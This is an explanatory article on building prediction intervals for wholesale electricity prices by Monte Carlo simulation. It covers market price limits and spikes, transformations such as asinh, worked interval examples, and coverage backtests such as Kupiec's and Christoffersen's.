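# Simulation-based prediction intervals for electricity prices: construction, calibration and coverage

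## Electricity prices and what a prediction interval promises

Electricity price forecasting is the prediction of wholesale power prices, mostly for delivery between a few minutes and two days ahead. It became a research field in the early 1990s, when Britain and the Scandinavian countries opened their power sectors to competition. For most of the time since, researchers have produced point forecasts, which give one number per delivery period. A prediction interval is a range issued in advance with a stated probability of containing the price, for example "between 60 and 130 GBP/MWh, with 90% probability" (GBP/MWh is pounds per megawatt-hour, the energy from one megawatt running for an hour). One way to construct an interval is to run a fitted price model forward thousands of times with random errors and read the bounds off the simulated prices. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices*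 (Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron, 2022), forecasts of intervals and distributions joined the mainstream only with a forecasting competition in 2014, and still made up no more than 15% of the indexed literature in 2022.

People who must commit themselves before they know the price need a range. A retailer that has not hedged its evening purchases can tolerate small forecast errors all year and still lose heavily on a few days of very high prices. A battery operator deciding when to discharge can profit from those same days.

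### How the markets set a price

Forecasters usually predict the price in the day-ahead auction. Buyers and sellers submit orders to a power exchange for every delivery period of the next day before a single deadline. For each period, the exchange ranks the sell orders from lowest to highest price and the buy orders from highest to lowest. The clearing price is where the resulting supply and demand curves cross. Most day-ahead auctions are uniform-price auctions, so everyone who trades gets that price. A wind farm that offered its output at 5 GBP/MWh earns 85 GBP/MWh if the last plant needed to meet demand is a gas plant offering at 85 GBP/MWh.

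The forecaster works on the morning of the day before delivery. All of the current day's prices are already public because the previous day's auction settled them. The grid operator's forecasts of demand, wind and solar output are usually public too. The first delivery period is 12 to 14 hours away, and the last is 36 to 38 hours away.

Since delivery day 1 October 2025, the coupled European day-ahead market has set a separate price for each quarter of an hour, so an ordinary day now has 96 prices instead of 24 (*15-Minute MTU in SDAC Was Implemented*, 2025, a press release from the NEMO Committee, which represents the exchanges). Great Britain is outside the coupling. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, 2026) studies a British auction that sets hourly prices and has a deadline of 09:20 on the day before delivery.

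Two further markets follow the auction. On the intraday market, participants adjust their positions as wind forecasts change and plants break down. Much of this trading is continuous, so one delivery period can have many prices, and most bids arrive in the last three or four hours before delivery. On the balancing market, the transmission system operator, which keeps the grid stable, closes any remaining gap between supply and demand by ordering plants to produce more or less. Settlement periods there can be as short as five minutes. *The Evolution of Probabilistic Price Forecasting Techniques* (O'Connor, Bahloul and colleagues, 2025) describes balancing prices as extremely volatile, with frequent spikes. An interval that works for the day-ahead price of a given hour is therefore of little use for predicting the balancing price of the same hour.

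Prices in the coupled markets also have legal limits. The day-ahead auction has a cap of 4,000 EUR/MWh, according to *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single day-ahead coupling* (2026) from ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators. The floor dropped from −500 to −600 EUR/MWh on trading day 28 May 2026, according to the NEMO Committee's *Harmonised Minimum Clearing Price for SDAC to Be Set to -600 EUR/MWh* (2026). If prices pass 70% of a limit in at least two delivery periods on at least two different days within 30 days, the cap automatically rises by 500 EUR/MWh or the floor drops by 100 four weeks later. Intraday trading has much wider limits of plus and minus 9,999 EUR/MWh, according to ACER's *Harmonised maximum and minimum clearing prices for single intraday coupling* (2026).

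On the public holiday of 1 May 2026, German day-ahead power cleared at −499.99 EUR/MWh, one cent above the price floor at the time, and the Hungarian exchange stayed at exactly −500 for two and a half hours, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Power prices Serbian SEEPEX exchange plunge*. Intraday prices that day then fell to −855.24. A forecaster can rule out day-ahead prices beyond the limits, but has to allow for many periods with exactly the same price, which a smooth bell curve cannot do. Prices also cluster within the limits, though less heavily. Maciejowska and colleagues cite an analysis of German supply and demand curves that found jumps in the price distribution at certain round prices.

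### Why prices spike and fall below zero

Storing electricity is expensive, so production has to match consumption at every moment, and a surplus at noon does little to relieve a shortage at six in the evening. The cost of the last plant needed to meet demand also rises very unevenly. Suppose a market has 15 GW of wind and nuclear power offered at 5 GBP/MWh, 15 GW of gas plants at 85 and 2 GW of old peaking plants at 300. If demand is 28 GW, gas sets the price at 85. The price stays at 85 if there is 3 GW more wind than forecast, but rises to 300 if there is 3 GW less, because gas can no longer cover the remaining demand. In this example, symmetric errors in the wind forecast lead to price errors only above the forecast.

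The clearing price can also fall below zero. When wind and solar output exceeds demand, some producers would rather pay to keep running than stop, either because they earn a subsidy for each unit they generate or because shutting down and restarting a plant is costly.

Agrawal and O'Sullivan plotted British electricity prices from 2023 and 2024 against forecast residual load, which is demand minus forecast wind and solar output. Prices were negative only when residual load was below 5 GW, and then in 10.1% of those hours. When residual load was 30 GW or more, the median price was 136.5 GBP/MWh, and 40.3% of prices were above 150 GBP/MWh.

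A spike is a short, extreme rise in price. There is no agreed threshold, so a count of spikes is meaningful only if the threshold is stated. Autumn 2026 had many spikes by any definition. On 9 November, with little wind across north-western Europe, German day-ahead power settled at 345.64 EUR/MWh, with some evening quarter-hours above 600. *Europe Power Prices Shoot Above €600 as Wind Collapses* (Brendel and Wertz, 2026) quotes an analyst who attributed the prices to scarcity as well as expensive gas. On 3 December, the German price peaked at 994.19 EUR/MWh and averaged 558.05 over the day, the highest daily average since autumn 2022. *Dunkelflaute lässt Strompreis auf Höchstwert von 994,19 Euro pro Megawattstunde steigen* (Enkhardt, 2026) adds that enough short-term storage could have lowered prices considerably. The Chinese financial news report *德国英国拉响电力警报* (Yicai, 2026) says that the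 German average was almost 135% above the previous day's, and that the British price rose by about 64% to about 326.86 GBP/MWh. Spikes also occur in summer. *Extreme heat puts pressure on the electricity system* (Young, 2026) reports British wholesale prices above 500 GBP/MWh during a heatwave on 23 June 2026.

For a longer view, Agrawal and O'Sullivan give these figures for hourly day-ahead prices in Great Britain:

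| GBP/MWh, unless hours | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 90.7 | 73.2 | 81.1 |
| Middle half of prices | 74.0 to 115.0 | 60.2 to 87.0 | 70.0 to 95.8 |
| Standard deviation | 36.2 | 28.7 | 35.2 |
| Lowest price | −75.7 | −21.3 | −29.4 |
| Highest price | 260 | 430 | 620 |
| Hours below zero | 86 | 139 | 149 |
| Hours above 150 | 537 | 78 | 123 |

Agrawal and O'Sullivan conclude that the centre of the distribution is fairly stable and the tails are not. The median stayed within about 18 GBP/MWh, while the annual maximum more than doubled and negative prices became more common. Not every extreme grew, since 2023 had more than four times as many hours above 150 GBP/MWh as 2025 and a much lower minimum price. But the worst hour did lie further from anything seen before, and a model fitted to 2023 and 2024 had no price above 430 GBP/MWh to learn from.

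The 2025 column also shows that prices were skewed and heavy-tailed. They were skewed because the highest price was 539 GBP/MWh above the median, while the lowest was only about 110 below it. The middle half of prices spanned 25.8 GBP/MWh, compared with about 47 for a normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same standard deviation. Prices in most hours were therefore much closer to the median than the standard deviation suggests, while a few were far more extreme, which is the pattern called heavy tails.

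### Quantiles, distributions and intervals

A point forecast is usually the expected price, though some forecasters give the median. A quantile forecast gives the level that the price should stay at or below with a stated probability, which is 95% for the 0.95 quantile. The predictive distribution is the full probability distribution for one future price, so it contains every quantile. A prediction interval is the range between two of these quantiles. The central 90% interval runs from the 0.05 quantile to the 0.95 quantile, with a 5% chance of a price below it and a 5% chance of a price above it. The point forecast need not be in the middle of the interval. For a winter evening when supply is tight, an interval from 60 to 130 GBP/MWh may be right for a point forecast of 80 GBP/MWh.

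Many papers, including the review by O'Connor and colleagues, call a prediction interval a confidence interval. In statistics, a confidence interval usually means a range for an unknown parameter, such as the mean price. Suppose a forecaster has 364 independent prices for the same hour, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 GBP/MWh. The 90% confidence interval for the mean is the sample average plus or minus 1.645 × 20/√364, or about 1.7 GBP/MWh. The 90% prediction interval for tomorrow's price is the sample average plus or minus about 33 GBP/MWh. More data would shrink the confidence interval towards zero width but leave the prediction interval almost unchanged, because tomorrow's price would vary even if the forecaster knew the mean perfectly.

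### Why plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations is a poor rule

The multiplier 1.645 comes from the normal distribution, 90% of which lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean. The multiplier is 0.674 for a 50% interval and 2.576 for a 99% interval. A forecaster who applies these to price errors assumes that the errors are normally distributed.

Suppose they follow a Laplace distribution instead, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The probability of an error larger than x, in either direction, is then exp(−x/b), and the standard deviation is b√2. With a standard deviation of 20 GBP/MWh, b is 14.14, and the results are easy to check by hand:

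| Stated probability | Half-width from the normal rule | Share of prices inside | Half-width actually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.5 | 61.5% | 9.8 |
| 90% | 32.9 | 90.2% | 32.6 |
| 99% | 51.5 | 97.4% | 65.1 |

The rule's 90% interval happens to be almost exactly right, but its 50% interval is more than a third too wide, and its 99% interval is so narrow that prices fall outside it 2.6 times as often as they should. A forecaster who checked only the 90% interval would miss both errors. The level at which the intervals change from too wide to too narrow depends on the distribution. For a Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which has still heavier tails, the 90% interval would contain 93.5% of prices and the 99% interval 97.9%.

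Both of these distributions are symmetric, so if the errors are skewed, an interval centred on the forecast will also be too wide on the side where prices rarely go and too narrow on the other. The remedy is to add quantiles from a realistic error distribution to the point forecast, without using the standard deviation. Simulation is one way to do this.

### Nominal, marginal and conditional coverage

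Nominal coverage is the probability attached to the interval, such as 90%. Empirical coverage is the share of realised prices that fell inside it. Calculated over all the hours of a test period, empirical coverage estimates marginal coverage, an average that can hide large differences between hours. In a year of 8,759 hours, 8,000 of them calm and 759 tight, intervals that contain the price in 95% of the calm hours and 40% of the tight ones have a marginal coverage of 90.2%. That is very close to a nominal 90%, but the intervals would be useless to a retailer whose unhedged evening purchases fall in the tight hours.

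Conditional coverage is stricter than marginal coverage. It requires a 90% interval to contain the price with 90% probability given what the forecaster knew when issuing it, including the hour of the day and the wind forecast. If L and U are the bounds, Y is the price and I is that information, marginal coverage means P(L ≤ Y ≤ U) = 0.90, while conditional coverage means P(L ≤ Y ≤ U | I) = 0.90 for every value of I. Conditional coverage implies marginal coverage, but not the reverse. The distinction matters for electricity because the spread of prices depends strongly on residual load, so intervals of constant width tend to be too wide on windy nights and too narrow on still winter evenings.

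Agrawal and O'Sullivan also use "conditional" for coverage in hours whose price turned out to be above 150 or 200 GBP/MWh. "Outcome-conditional coverage" is a better term, because forecasters can't know in advance which hours those will be, and even an ideal forecast may have coverage below 90% in them.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

A forecast is calibrated, or reliable, when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies, and sharp when its intervals are narrow. The established aim of the field is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means choosing the calibrated forecast with the narrowest intervals. Agrawal and O'Sullivan credit this aim to Gneiting and colleagues.

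A useful prediction interval needs to be both narrow and well calibrated. An interval one penny wide is extremely sharp but almost always misses the price. The simple baseline in Agrawal and O'Sullivan's comparison takes the quantiles of prices at the same hour over the previous 364 days. If next year resembles last year, its 90% intervals will contain about 90% of prices, but the range for 6 p.m. will be practically the same on a windy Sunday as on a freezing, windless Tuesday. A price model improves on this baseline by narrowing the range on the Sunday and widening or raising it on the Tuesday, while maintaining coverage on both.

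## How simulation turns a fitted model into an interval

A fitted price model consists of an equation that predicts the next price from known data and a distribution for the equation's errors. A point forecast uses only the equation. A Monte Carlo simulation also draws errors from the distribution, so that the simulated prices vary about as much as real prices should.

### The steps

Wu and Politis (2023), in *Bootstrap Prediction Inference of Non-linear Autoregressive Models*, set out the procedure for almost any model in which the next value depends on recent values and a random error. Electricity price forecasters usually add a transformation at the start and undo it at the end:

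1. Transform past prices to a scale on which the extremes are less extreme.
2. Fit the model to the transformed prices. This gives the coefficients and an error distribution.
3. Start from the latest known prices and any outside inputs, such as the wind forecast.
4. Draw one error at random.
5. Put it into the equation to get a simulated value for the next period.
6. Treat that value as if it had really occurred, draw a new error and compute the period after. Continue to the end of the horizon. The result is one simulated path.
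7. Go back to step 3 and repeat until there are n paths.
8. Undo the transformation.
9. For each period, sort the n simulated prices and take the 5% and 95% quantiles as the bounds of the 90% interval.

Simulating n price paths over h periods takes h × n draws. *Efficient Modeling and Forecasting of the Electricity Spot Price* (2014) simulates hourly prices 192 hours ahead, so 1,000 paths would take 192,000 draws, which an ordinary computer can generate quickly.

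Step 6 is often unnecessary for tomorrow's prices. Many day-ahead models have a separate equation for each hour, which links tomorrow's 6 p.m. price to prices from today and earlier. Every hour of tomorrow is then one step ahead, so simulated prices only have to be fed back for forecasts of the day after tomorrow and beyond. Intraday models take many more steps. *Simulation-based Forecasting for Intraday Power Markets* (Hirsch and Ziel, 2022) simulates price changes over five-minute intervals and adds them to the starting price.

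The errors in step 4 can come from an assumed distribution, such as the normal, or from past errors, and the choice has a large effect on coverage.

### A two-day example

Let P be the 6 p.m. price in GBP/MWh, and let the model use the transformed price

x = asinh((P − 50)/20),

where asinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, asinh(z) = ln(z + √(z² + 1)). Suppose x follows x(t) = 0.7x(t−1) + e from one day to the next, and e is normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.4. Today's price is 90, so today's x is asinh(2), or 1.44.

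Suppose the first error drawn for a simulated path is +0.20. Tomorrow's x is then 0.7 × 1.44 + 0.20 = 1.21. If the second error is −0.30, the next day's x is 0.7 × 1.21 − 0.30 = 0.55. Converting these values to prices with P = 50 + 20 sinh(x) gives about 81 GBP/MWh tomorrow and 62 the day after.

This model is simple enough that we can calculate the interval exactly. Two days ahead, x is normal with mean 0.7² × 1.44 = 0.71 and variance 0.4² × (1 + 0.7²) = 0.238, so its standard deviation is 0.49. The 5% and 95% quantiles of x are −0.10 and 1.51. Converted to prices, the 90% interval runs from 48.1 to 93.1 GBP/MWh, with a median of 65.4.

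Simulated bounds scatter around these values. The standard error of a simulated quantile is approximately √(p(1−p)/n)/f, where p is the quantile's probability and f is the height of the price density at that point. For the example, this gives:

| Number of paths | Standard error of lower bound (48.1) | Standard error of upper bound (93.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.1 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | 1.5 |
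| 10,000 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| 100,000 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

Simulating a hundred times as many paths makes the bounds ten times as precise. The upper bound is always less precise than the lower one because fewer simulated prices fall near it.

The interval extends 27.7 GBP/MWh above the median but only 17.3 below it, although the errors are symmetric. Both bounds are 0.80 from the median on the transformed scale, but sinh gets steeper away from zero, so a small step in x changes the price more than twice as much at the upper bound as at the lower one. The usual symmetric rule, the mean plus or minus 1.645 standard deviations, would give an interval from 43.9 to 90.7 GBP/MWh. That interval contains 91.9% of prices, close to the intended 90%, but 6.2% of prices are above it and only 1.9% are below.

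The width also changes with the latest price, even though the standard deviation of e is always 0.4:

| Latest price | Median two days ahead | 90% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | 7 to 52 | 45 |
| 50 | 50 | 32 to 68 | 36 |
| 90 | 65 | 48 to 93 | 45 |
| 300 | 96 | 67 to 157 | 90 |

The interval is two and a half times as wide after a price of 300 as after a price of 50, and it is skewed downwards after a price of 10. The transformation therefore helps the interval achieve conditional coverage, provided that real prices become more variable away from the centre in the same way.

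### Why not logarithms?

Uniejewski, Weron and Ziel report in *Variance stabilizing transformations for electricity spot price forecasting* that the logarithm is the most common way to dampen price spikes when all prices are positive. But it is undefined for zero and negative prices, and it exaggerates small changes in prices just above zero. A fall from 1 to 0.01 GBP/MWh is as large on the log scale as a fall from 100 to 1, so the fitting procedure would treat a harmless price drop on a windy night as an extreme movement.

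One could add a constant to every price before taking logarithms. The constant must be above 600 to allow for any price down to the European floor of −600 EUR/MWh. With a constant of 601, a rise from 50 to 500 EUR/MWh is an increase of only 0.53 on the log scale, compared with 2.30 without the constant. The shifted logarithm is nearly linear over the usual range of prices, so it does little to shrink spikes.

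The asinh transformation works for any price. It is almost linear near the centre and behaves like a logarithm far from it in both directions. In the example, which uses an invented centre of 50 and scale of 20, a price of −30 becomes −2.09, 250 becomes 3.00, and 450 becomes 3.69. In practice, the centre and scale come from the data. Uniejewski and colleagues subtract the median price and divide by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of prices from their median. This scale equals the standard deviation when prices are normally distributed, but a few spikes hardly affect it, while they can inflate the standard deviation.

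They compared 16 transformations on 12 sets of prices and recommended a different one, which replaces each price by its rank in the calibration sample, then by the value with the same rank in a normal distribution. This gave better point forecasts than many of the alternatives. But if the inverse transformation uses only the observed ranks, no simulated price can exceed the highest price in the sample. Clipping prices at three standard deviations also limits how high simulated prices can go. The asinh transformation has no such limit, but its inverse grows exponentially, so a simulated error in x that is slightly too large can produce an absurd price.

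Uniejewski (2025), in *Variance Stabilizing Transformations for Electricity Price Forecasting in Periods of Increased Volatility*, tested variance-stabilizing transformations on German, French and Spanish prices from 2015 to 2024. He added a parameter to asinh that sets its slope at the centre. The best single transformation reduced the mean absolute error of a linear model with more than 150 inputs by up to 14.6%. Gains were modest in 2019 and 2020 and much larger in the energy crisis that followed. No setting was best for every market and sample length.

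These results are for point forecasts. The textbook section *Transformations and adjustments* warns that a transformation sometimes has little effect on the forecasts but a large effect on the intervals. A forecaster who wants intervals should therefore choose a transformation by testing the intervals it produces.

### What survives the way back

Quantiles can be converted directly from the transformed scale to prices. Because sinh is an increasing function, x is below 1.51 exactly when P is below 93.1, so both events have a probability of 95%. The same holds for any transformation that preserves the order of prices. Chatfield (1998) notes in *Prediction Intervals* that an interval with 95% probability on the log scale still has 95% probability after conversion back to the original scale, and that it will generally be asymmetric, as it should be.

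Converting the mean of x back to a price does not give the mean price. In the example, it gives 65.4 GBP/MWh, which is the median price. The mean price is 67.3 GBP/MWh, because an upward error in x raises the price by more than an equal downward error lowers it. Someone who buys the same amount of power every evening needs the mean, since expected costs, unlike medians, can be added across days. R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) gives the same reason for sometimes preferring the mean.

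The documentation for fable, a forecasting package for R, includes an approximate correction that adds half the variance of x times the second derivative of the inverse transformation. Here that gives 67.2, very close to the exact value. A simulation needs no correction if the forecaster converts every draw to a price before averaging, but the average converges only if the price distribution has a finite mean. If e had a Student t distribution, the mean of sinh(x) would not exist, and the simulated average would keep jumping however many draws were added, although the quantiles would still converge.

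### When a formula is enough

For a linear model with normal errors, simulation is optional. Chatfield gives the standard formula, in which a 90% interval is the point forecast plus or minus 1.645 times the standard deviation of the forecast error at the given horizon. The asinh example meets these conditions on the transformed scale, so it has an exact answer. Chatfield generally prefers the formula when its assumptions are at least roughly true, because it is simple.

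The formula stops working when the recursion is non-linear. Such a model has the form X(t+1) = G(X(t), e), where G is a non-linear function and e is the error. Two steps ahead, the value is G(G(X(t), e₁), e₂), so the first error passes through G again. Because G is non-linear, positive and negative first errors no longer cancel out. Setting future errors to zero then gives neither the mean nor, in general, the median, and the spread has no simple formula. Neural networks are a common case. R-bloggers' *Prediction intervals for NNETAR models* (2017) simulates a neural network autoregression, whose inputs are past values of the series, and suggests a few hundred or a few thousand paths.

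A model that switches between a calm and a spiky regime can have a predictive distribution with two peaks, for example one near 80 GBP/MWh and a smaller one near 300, with hardly any probability between them. Simulated prices show this gap, which can't be seen from a mean and standard deviation alone. Chatfield notes that the sensible forecast may then be two separate ranges.

Even a linear model may need simulation if the user wants an interval for something other than a single price. In the example, the 90% interval is 57.2 to 101.2 for tomorrow and 48.1 to 93.1 for the day after. Averaging the bounds gives 52.6 to 97.1, which is too wide for the average price of the two days, because prices that are extreme on one day are often less extreme on the other. The correct interval comes from averaging the prices within each path and then taking quantiles of those averages. The same method works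 for a weekly average, as long as the paths reproduce the dependence between hours and days.

Expected profit also depends on the whole distribution of prices, not only the mean. Suppose a gas plant costs 85 GBP/MWh to run and can stay off when the price is lower. It would earn nothing at the mean price of 67.3 GBP/MWh, but the price two days ahead has about a 10% probability of exceeding 85, and the plant's expected margin is about 1.2 GBP for each megawatt-hour it could produce. The forecaster estimates this by computing the margin in every simulated path, including the zeros, and taking the average.

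The non-linear step can also be the market's supply curve. In *Using published bid/ask curves to error dress spot electricity price forecasts*, Steinbakk, Lenkoski and colleagues (2018) simulated errors in traded volume on the Nordic power exchange Nord Pool. They used a forecast of the supply curve to convert a point forecast of the price into a volume, added random errors to that volume, and converted each simulated volume back into a price with the same curve. The volume errors for a given hour were close to normal, but the resulting price distributions were strongly asymmetric wherever the supply curve was steep. These distributions were also better than those made by adding normal or empirical price errors of constant spread. The supply curve replaces sinh here, with the advantage that its shape comes from actual bids and changes from day to day.

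### How many draws are enough

The effect of a finite number of draws on coverage has a neat exact form. Suppose the model is perfect, so that the n simulated prices and the real price all come independently from the same continuous distribution. The simulated prices divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. The real price is equally likely to fall into any of them, because nothing distinguishes it from the simulated ones. An interval from the k-th smallest to the k-th largest simulated price leaves out k gaps at each end. Its expected coverage is therefore

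(n + 1 − 2k)/(n + 1).

With n = 1,000 and k = 50, the expected coverage is 901/1,001, or 90.01%. Even with 19 draws, the interval from the smallest to the largest has an expected coverage of exactly 90%.

Nineteen draws are still too few, because expected coverage is an average over many possible sets of draws, and any one set may be bunched together or spread out. For a 90% interval, the standard deviation of coverage between sets of n draws is about √(0.09/n), which is 6.5 percentage points at n = 19 (by the exact formula), 3.0 at n = 100, 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.3 at n = 10,000.

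If the forecaster draws new random errors for every hour, the simulation noise largely averages out over a year and marginal coverage is near 90% even with few paths, though the individual intervals are still needlessly erratic. If the forecaster reuses one set of errors for every hour, the noise doesn't average out, so a set that gives 88% coverage on the first day will tend to do so all year.

Wider intervals need more draws. With 100 draws, the range from smallest to largest has an expected coverage of 99/101, or 98.0%, so a 99% interval is impossible without an assumption about the tails. Without one, a 99% interval needs at least 199 draws, and with exactly 199 its bounds are the smallest and largest draws, which are very noisy.

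More draws reduce simulation noise but don't correct errors in the model. If the standard deviation of e in the example is really 0.5 and the forecaster uses 0.4, the 90% interval covers only about 81% of prices, even with a million draws. Wu and Politis point out that intervals read directly from the simulated quantiles also tend to cover too little in small samples, because the simulation uses the estimated coefficients as if they were the true ones.

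### What the random errors leave out

Hyndsight's *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing, a family of forecasting models that give recent data more weight, may cover only 71% to 87% of held-out values. The post attributes this to missing sources of uncertainty. Most time series intervals account only for future shocks, the random errors in step 4. O'Connor and colleagues call such inherent randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and call uncertainty from limited knowledge or data epistemic. An ensemble from a single fitted model often includes only aleatoric uncertainty.

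**Estimated parameters.** In practice, the example's coefficient of 0.7 would be an estimate. With 364 days of data, its standard error would be about 0.037, and ignoring this would lower the two-day interval's coverage from 90% to about 89.6%. With 50 days, the standard error would be 0.10 and coverage about 87%. Chatfield likewise considers the effect potentially important below about 50 observations and usually small compared with other problems above that. But the example has only one coefficient, whereas Uniejewski's linear model has more than 150 inputs, and he fitted it to samples as short as 56 days. According to freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016), intervals from ordinary regression usually allow for uncertainty in the estimated coefficients, but standard time series intervals do not. A simulation can include this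 uncertainty by varying the coefficients from path to path.

Forecasts of tomorrow's electricity price rely on forecasts of demand, wind and solar output, which are also uncertain. *The role of probabilistic load and renewable prediction* (Uniejewski and Ziel, 2025) illustrates how this uncertainty affects the price, using a supply curve that gets steeper as residual load rises. If residual load is exactly 30 GW, the price is 92 EUR/MWh. If residual load is uncertain but centred on 30 GW, the steepening curve raises the expected price to 122.44 EUR/MWh. Using only the best forecast of residual load would therefore get both the centre and the width of the price distribution wrong.

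A simulation can also draw the price model's inputs, such as wind output. *Scenario generation of intraday electricity price paths for optimal trading* (2026) builds price paths either from the price model's past errors or from past errors in forecasts of those inputs. Combining the two can count the same errors twice. If the forecaster fitted the price model to wind forecasts, the model's errors already include the effect of wrong wind forecasts, so simulating wind as well would make the intervals too wide. If the forecaster fitted it to actual wind output, its errors leave out that effect, and the intervals will be too narrow unless the simulation adds it.

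The choice of model is the hardest source of uncertainty to include, because a model's own errors contain little information about how a different model would have behaved. Hyndsight also notes that the process behind the data may change, as it did when European day-ahead prices switched to quarter-hours in 2025. Chatfield describes how Draper compared ten econometric models of the oil price fitted to data up to 1980. Their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, and none of their intervals contained the actual price. Only about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future given the selected model, which is the part forecasters normally simulate.

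A forecaster can divide the simulated paths among several plausible models, in proportion to how credible each one is. This widens the intervals where the models disagree, but a price still has almost no probability if it has almost none under every model. In the asinh example, the probability that the price rises from 90 GBP/MWh to above 300 two days later is about one in eight million.

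## Testing whether intervals cover as often as they claim

An ensemble that leaves out a source of uncertainty gives intervals that are too narrow. To find out by how much, the forecaster issues intervals for a period not used to build the model and counts how many prices fall inside. The count is random, so even perfectly calibrated 90% intervals will rarely contain exactly 90% of prices. Statistical tests check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain, but a year of data is often too little to tell.

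### The hit sequence

For a given delivery hour, say 6 p.m., the interval issued for day t has bounds L(t) and U(t). The hit I(t) is 1 if the price is between these bounds and 0 otherwise. Empirical coverage is the average of the hits. According to *Forecasting Electricity Prices*, studies typically report either empirical coverage or its difference from nominal coverage, called the average coverage error.

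Most of the tests come from banking. A bank's 1% value at risk is the loss the bank should exceed on only 1% of days, so it works like one bound of a prediction interval. Banking papers often use "hit" for a loss beyond the bound, which is called a miss here.

If the model is right, tomorrow's price has a 10% chance of falling outside its 90% interval, regardless of whether earlier prices fell outside theirs. If the model is wrong, these misses can be too frequent or too rare, or they can follow a pattern.

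### Kupiec's test of the number of misses

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed the standard test of the first property. Suppose there are x misses in n days. If each day has an independent probability p of a miss, the probability of the observed sequence is

pˣ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

This is largest at p = x/n, the observed miss rate. The test compares that maximum with the value at the claimed miss rate α, which is 0.10 for a 90% interval. Twice the logarithm of the ratio is

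LR = 2[x ln(x/(nα)) + (n − x) ln((n − x)/(n(1 − α)))].

LR is zero when the number of misses, x, equals nα, and grows as x moves away from nα. For small differences it is close to (x − nα)²/(nα(1 − α)), the square of an approximately standard normal variable. LR therefore approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, and a correct interval has about a 5% chance of producing an LR above 3.84, or 1.96².

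Over 364 days, a 90% interval should miss 36.4 times on average. With 48 misses, the first term in the brackets is 48 ln(48/36.4) = 13.28 and the second is 316 ln(316/327.6) = −11.39, so LR is 3.77 and the interval passes. With 49 misses, LR is 4.42 and it fails. The interval can also fail by missing too rarely. It passes with 26 misses but fails with 25. It therefore passes if its empirical coverage is between 86.8% and 92.9%.

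The choice of test can change the result when the number of misses is near the rejection threshold. *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) describes a variant that divides x − nα by its standard deviation, √(nα(1 − α)). For 48 misses this gives 2.03, which is above 1.96, so the same interval fails. A forecaster who worries only about too little coverage can use a one-sided test based on exact binomial probabilities, as in *Generalized Dynamic Factor Models and Volatilities* (2018). The interval fails that test at 47 or more misses.

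### How little a year can detect

The power of a test is the probability that it rejects an interval that really is wrong. For Kupiec's test of a nominal 90% interval at the 5% level, binomial calculations give approximately:

| True coverage | Rejected after 364 days | Rejected after 1,092 days |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 5% |
| 88% | 22% | 55% |
| 87% | 42% | 87% |
| 85% | 81% | over 99% |

A 90% interval that misses 13% of prices instead of 10% is still more likely to pass than fail a coverage test on a year of data. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that coverage is 90%, and a study should report the empirical coverage and the number of days alongside the test result.

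Wide intervals are harder to test because they produce few misses. Campbell reports Kupiec's calculation for a bank whose losses exceed its stated 1% value at risk on 3% of days. The test has a 65% chance of detecting the error with one year of data and about a 90% chance with two. If there are no misses, the formula for the test statistic contains the logarithm of zero. In *Testing interval forecasts*, Dumitrescu, Hurlin and Madkour (2011) could not compute the statistic for about 8% of their simulated samples of 250 days at a 1% miss rate. Setting 0 × ln 0 to zero, its limiting value, solves this problem.

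### Christoffersen's test of independence

Kupiec's test does not account for the order of the misses. In *Evaluating interval forecasts*, Christoffersen (1998) objected that most of the literature tested only average coverage and assumed that errors had constant variance, even when they clearly did not. His independence test checks whether a miss is more likely after another miss than after a hit.

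Suppose a 90% interval misses 36 times in 364 days, 14 of them directly after another miss, with no miss on the first or last day. The 363 pairs of consecutive days are then:

| | Miss on the next day | Hit on the next day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a miss | 14 | 22 | 36 |
| After a hit | 22 | 305 | 327 |
| Total | 36 | 327 | 363 |

The miss rate is 14/36, or 38.9%, after a miss and 22/327, or 6.7%, after a hit. If misses were independent, both rates should be near the pooled rate of 36/363, or 9.9%, and only three or four misses should directly follow another miss.

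The test is again a likelihood ratio. With two separate rates, the log-likelihood is

14 ln 0.389 + 22 ln 0.611 + 22 ln 0.067 + 305 ln 0.933 = −104.68.

With one common rate, it is

36 ln 0.099 + 327 ln 0.901 = −117.34.

These sums use unrounded rates. Twice the difference is 25.3. The model with two rates has one extra parameter, so the critical value is again 3.84. The interval therefore fails this test, even though its empirical coverage is 90.1% and its Kupiec statistic is only 0.005.

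The joint test checks coverage and independence together. *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates* (Lopez, 1998) gives its statistic as the sum of the other two, which has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom and a 5% critical value of 5.99. Here the sum is still 25.3. Strictly, both parts should use the same 363 days, because the first day has no predecessor. Dumitrescu and colleagues attribute a discrepancy between published false rejection rates to this detail.

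Papers usually call the joint test the "conditional coverage test", but it conditions only on whether the previous interval missed. It does not test whether misses depend on other information, such as the wind forecast, so intervals can pass it and still lack conditional coverage in the full sense.

The joint test can be less likely than the independence test to detect clustered exceedances. Campbell gives the example of a 5% value at risk with correct average coverage, where the bank's losses exceed it 20% of the time after an exceedance and 4.2% of the time otherwise. In a year of daily data, the independence test detects this 56% of the time and the joint test 50%, because the joint test also checks average coverage, which is correct here. Lopez simulated returns with changing volatility and estimated the 1% value at risk from the previous 500 returns, a method that responds slowly to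 such changes. Over 250 days, the joint test rejected these estimates only 33.1% of the time.

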